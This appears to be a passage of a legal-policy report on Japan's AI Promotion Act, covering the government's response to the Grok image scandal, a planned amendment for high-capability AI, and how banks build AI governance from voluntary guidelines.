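The cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July 2026, under a policy of revising the plan every year for the time being. AI agents had spread quickly, and the government now wants organisations to rethink how they work and make decisions on the assumption that AI is available. The new plan keeps the four basic policies and adds three commitments on governance. The government will use Article 16 more flexibly. It will keep reviewing its rules on AI, including the Act, without waiting until problems force it to. It will also set up a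 process in the headquarters to prompt checks of laws and guidelines.

### How the government has used the Act

Fukuoka ended the newsletter by saying that the law's significance would depend on how the government applied it, and promised to return to the subject once there was something to assess. Fukuoka does not appear to have published that follow-up by December 2026. In January 2026, two colleagues at the firm covered the Appropriateness Guidelines and the first plan in *AI関連制度整備の世界的潮流* (Tsuda and Fujii, 2026). They called the Act, the guidelines and the plan the three pillars of Japan's national AI strategy, but it was too early for them to judge the results.

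The first prominent test came that same month, when users of the social network X were using its AI tool, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. On 16 January the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements. Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports that X had not yet replied and that Onoda was ready to consider legal measures. Officials also sent X written questions about how it protected people's privacy and likenesses, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

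The government asked X to report its plans and said it might issue guidance under the AI law if nothing improved, according to a Kyodo report carried by Bernama (2026). So the request came before any formal guidance under Article 16. It is not clear how X answered or whether guidance followed.

The case still shows that the Act adds little when a company does not respond. Guidance would have been another request, which the government could not enforce with an order or a fine. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had meanwhile restricted access to Grok, but the Act does not give the Japanese government that power. Onoda named X and Grok at a press conference without using any special procedure. The publicity probably added little pressure, since the scandal was already international news.

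By autumn the government was working on stronger powers. Fukuoka had noted that the Act provides for its own review but sets no date, unlike the personal information law, which the government reviews every three years. The drafters intended the review clause for risks that became apparent only after the Act was in force. In October a new council under the chief cabinet secretary put the review on its agenda, and governance measures were to be worked out after the new year, 日本時事新聞 reports.

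On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft of the changes. Companies whose AI exceeds a certain capability level would have to take safety measures and report to the state. The state could issue recommendations and then orders, backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞. The group's outline of 18 November targets AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with, for example, chemical or biological weapons. It covers foreign companies and would penalize companies only for failing to report or disobeying an order, according to the same news site.

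Kyodo reported, in a story relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家, that the government had settled the main points of an amendment by the end of the month. The amendment would also require companies that develop or operate high-performance AI to report serious accidents. The government gave the danger of AI escaping human control as one reason.

This is still a plan, and parliament has yet to vote on it. Fukuoka's study group had already heard the idea at the 2024 hearing, where Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary proposed requiring developers of very high-risk models to notify the government, which would monitor them.

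The amendment would depart from Fukuoka's principle that penalties belong in sector laws, though only for powerful models that no sector law clearly covers. Fukuoka could dismiss arguments over the meaning of "AI" because nobody risked a penalty. Under the amendment, developers would need to know exactly which models could expose them to one, and the government would have to set that threshold while AI's capabilities are changing quickly.

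## How a company turns voluntary guidelines into rules

No Japanese law defines AI governance. A bank that wants to follow the AI Guidelines for Business must decide for itself who may approve an AI tool, what staff may type into it and when to switch it off. Fukuoka and Toshiyuki Yamamoto, his colleague at Nishimura & Asahi, advise financial institutions on these decisions in their August 2025 newsletter, *Legal Risk Management and Governance Framework for the Use of AI*.

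### The regulator's discussion paper

The newsletter comments on *AI Discussion Paper Version 1.0*, published in March 2025 by the Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises Japan's banks, insurers and securities firms. The FSA surveyed 130 firms for the paper in late 2024. More than 90% used AI of some kind, and about 70% of those made generative AI available to staff in general. Very few let it answer customers directly, partly because of hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible.

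The FSA worried that fear of risks and rules was holding firms back. It therefore warned of a "risk of not taking on challenges," meaning that a firm that avoids AI may fall behind and struggle to offer good services in the medium to long term. Officials also thought it unreasonable to demand that AI never make a mistake.

Fukuoka and Yamamoto accept this reasoning and conclude that institutions must be proactive, though a regulated industry has to balance this with caution. But the two risks fall on different people. A bank that adopts AI too slowly mostly loses business, and its customers can go elsewhere. If a bank's chatbot misleads a customer about a loan, the customer may bear the loss.

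The Financial Services Agency published a new version of its discussion paper in March 2026, after a six-month forum with the industry. *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026) repeats the warning about inaction and states that it sets no yardstick for supervision. The main change is in customer service, where the new version gives examples of safeguards because firms had begun to let AI deal with customers. One firm had launched an avatar in August 2025 that answers questions and handles changes of address.

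### A bank adopts generative AI

A regional bank might use generative AI to summarise documents for staff, suggest answers to call-centre workers, and run a website chatbot that answers customers with no employee in between. Fukuoka and Yamamoto, following the FSA, class these as internal use, indirect use in customer-facing services and direct use, respectively. The same model could do all three jobs, but an employee has a chance to catch a mistake in a summary, while the chatbot's mistakes go straight to the customer.

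Senior management starts by setting the bank's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will accept. Staff need more specific guidance than "We accept low risk," so the board might decide that employees must check every suggested answer before passing it on, and that the chatbot may explain fees but not recommend investments.

The bank then publishes a short AI policy and writes detailed internal rules on personal data, confidential information, copyright and reporting to the board. These rules turn the voluntary guidelines into obligations for particular people. An employee who pastes a customer's loan file into an unapproved tool breaks the bank's rules and may face discipline, even if the AI Promotion Act has no rule against it. The bank can impose similar obligations on its software supplier by contract.

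One department has to coordinate the work, since IT, planning, legal and risk staff are all involved. At many institutions the digital transformation unit takes the lead. Fukuoka and Yamamoto add that having someone who knows AI may matter as much as the choice of department, because such expertise is still scarce.

The bank also needs a procedure for approving each use. Under a risk-based approach, it should spend most of its effort where a mistake would do most harm. At the forum, the FSA heard of firms that let business departments clear low-risk internal uses with a checklist but send customer-facing uses to specialists for review. Applied to this bank, the approach could look like this:

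| Use | Main danger | Approval | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | Staff rely on a false summary or leak confidential data | Department head, with a checklist | Spot checks and usage logs |
| Suggesting answers to call-centre staff | Staff repeat a false answer to a customer | Review by the risk department | Staff check each answer; the bank counts errors |
| Website chatbot | A customer acts on a false answer | Specialist review and testing, then senior management | Stored conversations, regular review and follow-up calls |

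Banks already divide risk control among the business departments, risk management and compliance, and internal audit, a structure known as the three lines of defence. Fukuoka and Yamamoto advise banks to build AI controls into this structure. The retail department would run the chatbot and watch for errors. Risk and compliance staff would question the test results and could block the launch, and the auditors would later check whether both groups had done their jobs.

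AI changes so fast that it is hard to keep risk staff separate from the business side. One firm at the forum brought its risk staff into projects from the start, but was still asking how clearly to separate the two. Early involvement saves time, but a risk officer who helped design a chatbot will find it hard to reject.

After the launch, the bank measures accuracy and errors, reports them to management and changes its rules when they turn out to be wrong. This process is agile governance within one company. The FSA's examples include telling customers that they are dealing with AI and letting them switch to a person at any time. A bank can also start by using the chatbot for administrative tasks and add other tasks after some experience with it. Fukuoka and Yamamoto recommend having a plan in case the supplier suspends the service or ends the contract.

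Human review is the obvious safeguard, but the two lawyers point out that having a person review every step may cancel the benefit of using AI. The bank needs to know roughly how large each risk is so it can decide where review is worthwhile.

### Why the risk is hard to measure

The AI Guidelines for Business define risk by the size of a harm and its likelihood. Banks are used to calculating both from past data, assuming that losses follow a certain probability distribution. Fukuoka and Yamamoto stress that this method often doesn't work for AI.

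Suppose the bank has 10,000 similar loans. In past years about 2% of such borrowers defaulted, and each default cost the bank ¥1 million. The bank can expect about 200 defaults next year and a loss of about ¥200 million. It can also use the variation between past years to estimate how much it would lose in an unusually bad year.

Suppose staff put 500 test questions to the chatbot and find no seriously wrong answers. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. If the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year, it could give anywhere from zero to about 600 seriously wrong answers.

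The cost of each wrong answer is just as uncertain. A customer might lose nothing by asking again, or lose ¥5 million by acting on the answer. Multiplying the extremes gives a yearly loss between zero and ¥3 billion, excluding damage to the bank's reputation. That range is too wide to help the board decide. If the supplier updates the model next month, the results of the 500 tests no longer apply to the chatbot customers are using.

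Fukuoka and Yamamoto think that banks may have to rely on qualitative judgement and sort risks into types. For each use of AI, they suggest considering factors such as who sees the output, what data goes in, how far a person is involved and whether anyone can explain the result. Minoda similarly reads the AI Guidelines for Business to mean that companies should rate each type of use, for instance as high, medium or low risk, and plan safeguards for each level. The company chooses these ratings itself, whereas the EU sets its risk levels by statute.

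Departments may disagree about ratings like these. The retail department may call the chatbot medium risk because nobody has complained, while compliance calls it high risk because the same bad answer could reach thousands of people. Fukuoka and Yamamoto concede that it is difficult to set a single standard for every department's AI, and recommend an agile mindset of "thinking while running". The bank can at least learn while it uses the chatbot. Reviewing 50,000 real conversations would narrow the range far more than 500 tests, provided the model stays the same.

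The problem is also smaller for older kinds of AI. Banks hold years of repayment records, and quite a few firms told the FSA that AI trained on their own data assesses credit fairly accurately. The lawyers' point applies most strongly to generative AI.

### Checklists and legal compliance

Fukuoka and Yamamoto recommend checklists for approving a model, but warn that rigid checklists and excessive manuals can be counterproductive. Staff may concentrate on completing the procedure and forget the risk it was meant to reduce. For example, a form might include a box for whether a person reviews the chatbot's suggestions at the call centre. The manager can truthfully tick "yes" even if employees have ten seconds per answer and never reject a suggestion. A more useful check would be to insert some false answers and count how many the employees catch.

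The lawyers also warn that AI governance does not guarantee compliance with the law, so the legal department has to take part. A bank may choose to tolerate a small risk of a clumsy answer but not a small breach of a statute, and a "low" rating on an internal form is no defence to such a breach.

The bank's chatbot could pass every internal test and still run into at least three laws:

- If it recommends an investment, the rules on soliciting customers may apply. The FSA says that this depends on the facts of the case.
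- If customers' personal data goes into the prompts, the bank normally has to supervise the AI supplier as a contractor handling that data. Experts at the forum added that the bank must check that the supplier will not use the data for further training without its instructions.
- If the chatbot looks up material online to write its answers, it may reproduce text protected by copyright. Fukuoka and Yamamoto urge particular caution with this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation.

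Guidance can sometimes settle a legal doubt without a new law. Securities firms may not freely share certain non-public information with their subsidiaries, and some worried that this stopped them from passing customer conversations to a subsidiary that builds their AI. The FSA confirmed that an existing exception for maintaining computer systems also covers developing them, as long as the firm prevents leaks. Nakayama complains that companies cannot tell where the legal limits lie, and in this case the FSA's guidance clarified one.

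### How voluntary the guidelines are

Tsugihiro Okada and Fumiya Igarashi of the law firm Baker McKenzie argue that the label "soft law" can mislead businesses. Their main example is the agriculture ministry's guidelines on contracts for AI and data, which are meant to protect farmers' know-how. When farmers or cooperatives buy smart farming equipment with a government subsidy, their service contracts must comply with these guidelines. Okada and Igarashi mention that some scholars call such rules "semi-hard law".

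The farming rule is a requirement, but it applies only to people who take the subsidy, and it does not involve the AI Guidelines for Business. Okada and Igarashi also write that a company that ignores guidelines can lose partnerships and market opportunities and may harm its reputation. They give no example, so this claim is better read as a prediction.

The government could use its purchasing in the same way, by refusing to buy from suppliers that ignore its guidelines. So far the clearest duty is on the government itself, because a Digital Agency guideline on buying and using generative AI requires national ministries to appoint a chief AI officer, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Practical Manual for Establishing a Chief AI Officer and Implementing AI Governance* (2026). The institute only recommends such an officer to private companies, and it offers them sample contract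 clauses and a procurement checklist. If the bank put one of those clauses into its contract with the chatbot's supplier, it could enforce the clause in court, but it is not clear how many companies use such clauses.

Lawyers also expect the guidelines to matter in lawsuits. Inoue and Kamata (2025) write in *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI* that the AI Guidelines for Business may influence procurement, administrative guidance and how courts interpret the law. Kitahama Partners make a similar forecast about liability for AI agents. If a customer sued the bank over a wrong answer, the court would probably consider whether the bank had taken reasonable care. The customer could cite the guidelines to show what a careful company does, and the bank could cite them in its defence if it had followed them. This is plausible, but Inoue and Kamata name no judgment in which a court has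 used the guidelines this way.

There is better evidence that companies read the guidelines. Only about half a year after the ministries published the first version of the AI Guidelines for Business, many firms said in the FSA's survey that they had consulted them when writing their internal rules. They also used industry guidance and foreign laws such as the EU's. But the survey was voluntary, and a firm can consult guidelines without following them.

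Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026) reports the result of a Bank of Japan survey. In the central bank's spring 2024 survey, the share was about 30%, or about 60% including trials. These figures show that financial institutions overcame their hesitation to use AI, but they don't measure how well those institutions control the risks.

Banks also have more reason than most companies to follow the guidelines, because the Financial Services Agency (FSA) can inspect them and order them to improve. According to *Access FSA No.271* (2026), the agency will refer to the paper's examples of safeguards when firms ask for advice on AI. A bank planning a chatbot would be unwise to ignore those examples. An online shop with the same chatbot has no comparable supervisor, so the guidelines remain for the shop much closer to ordinary advice.
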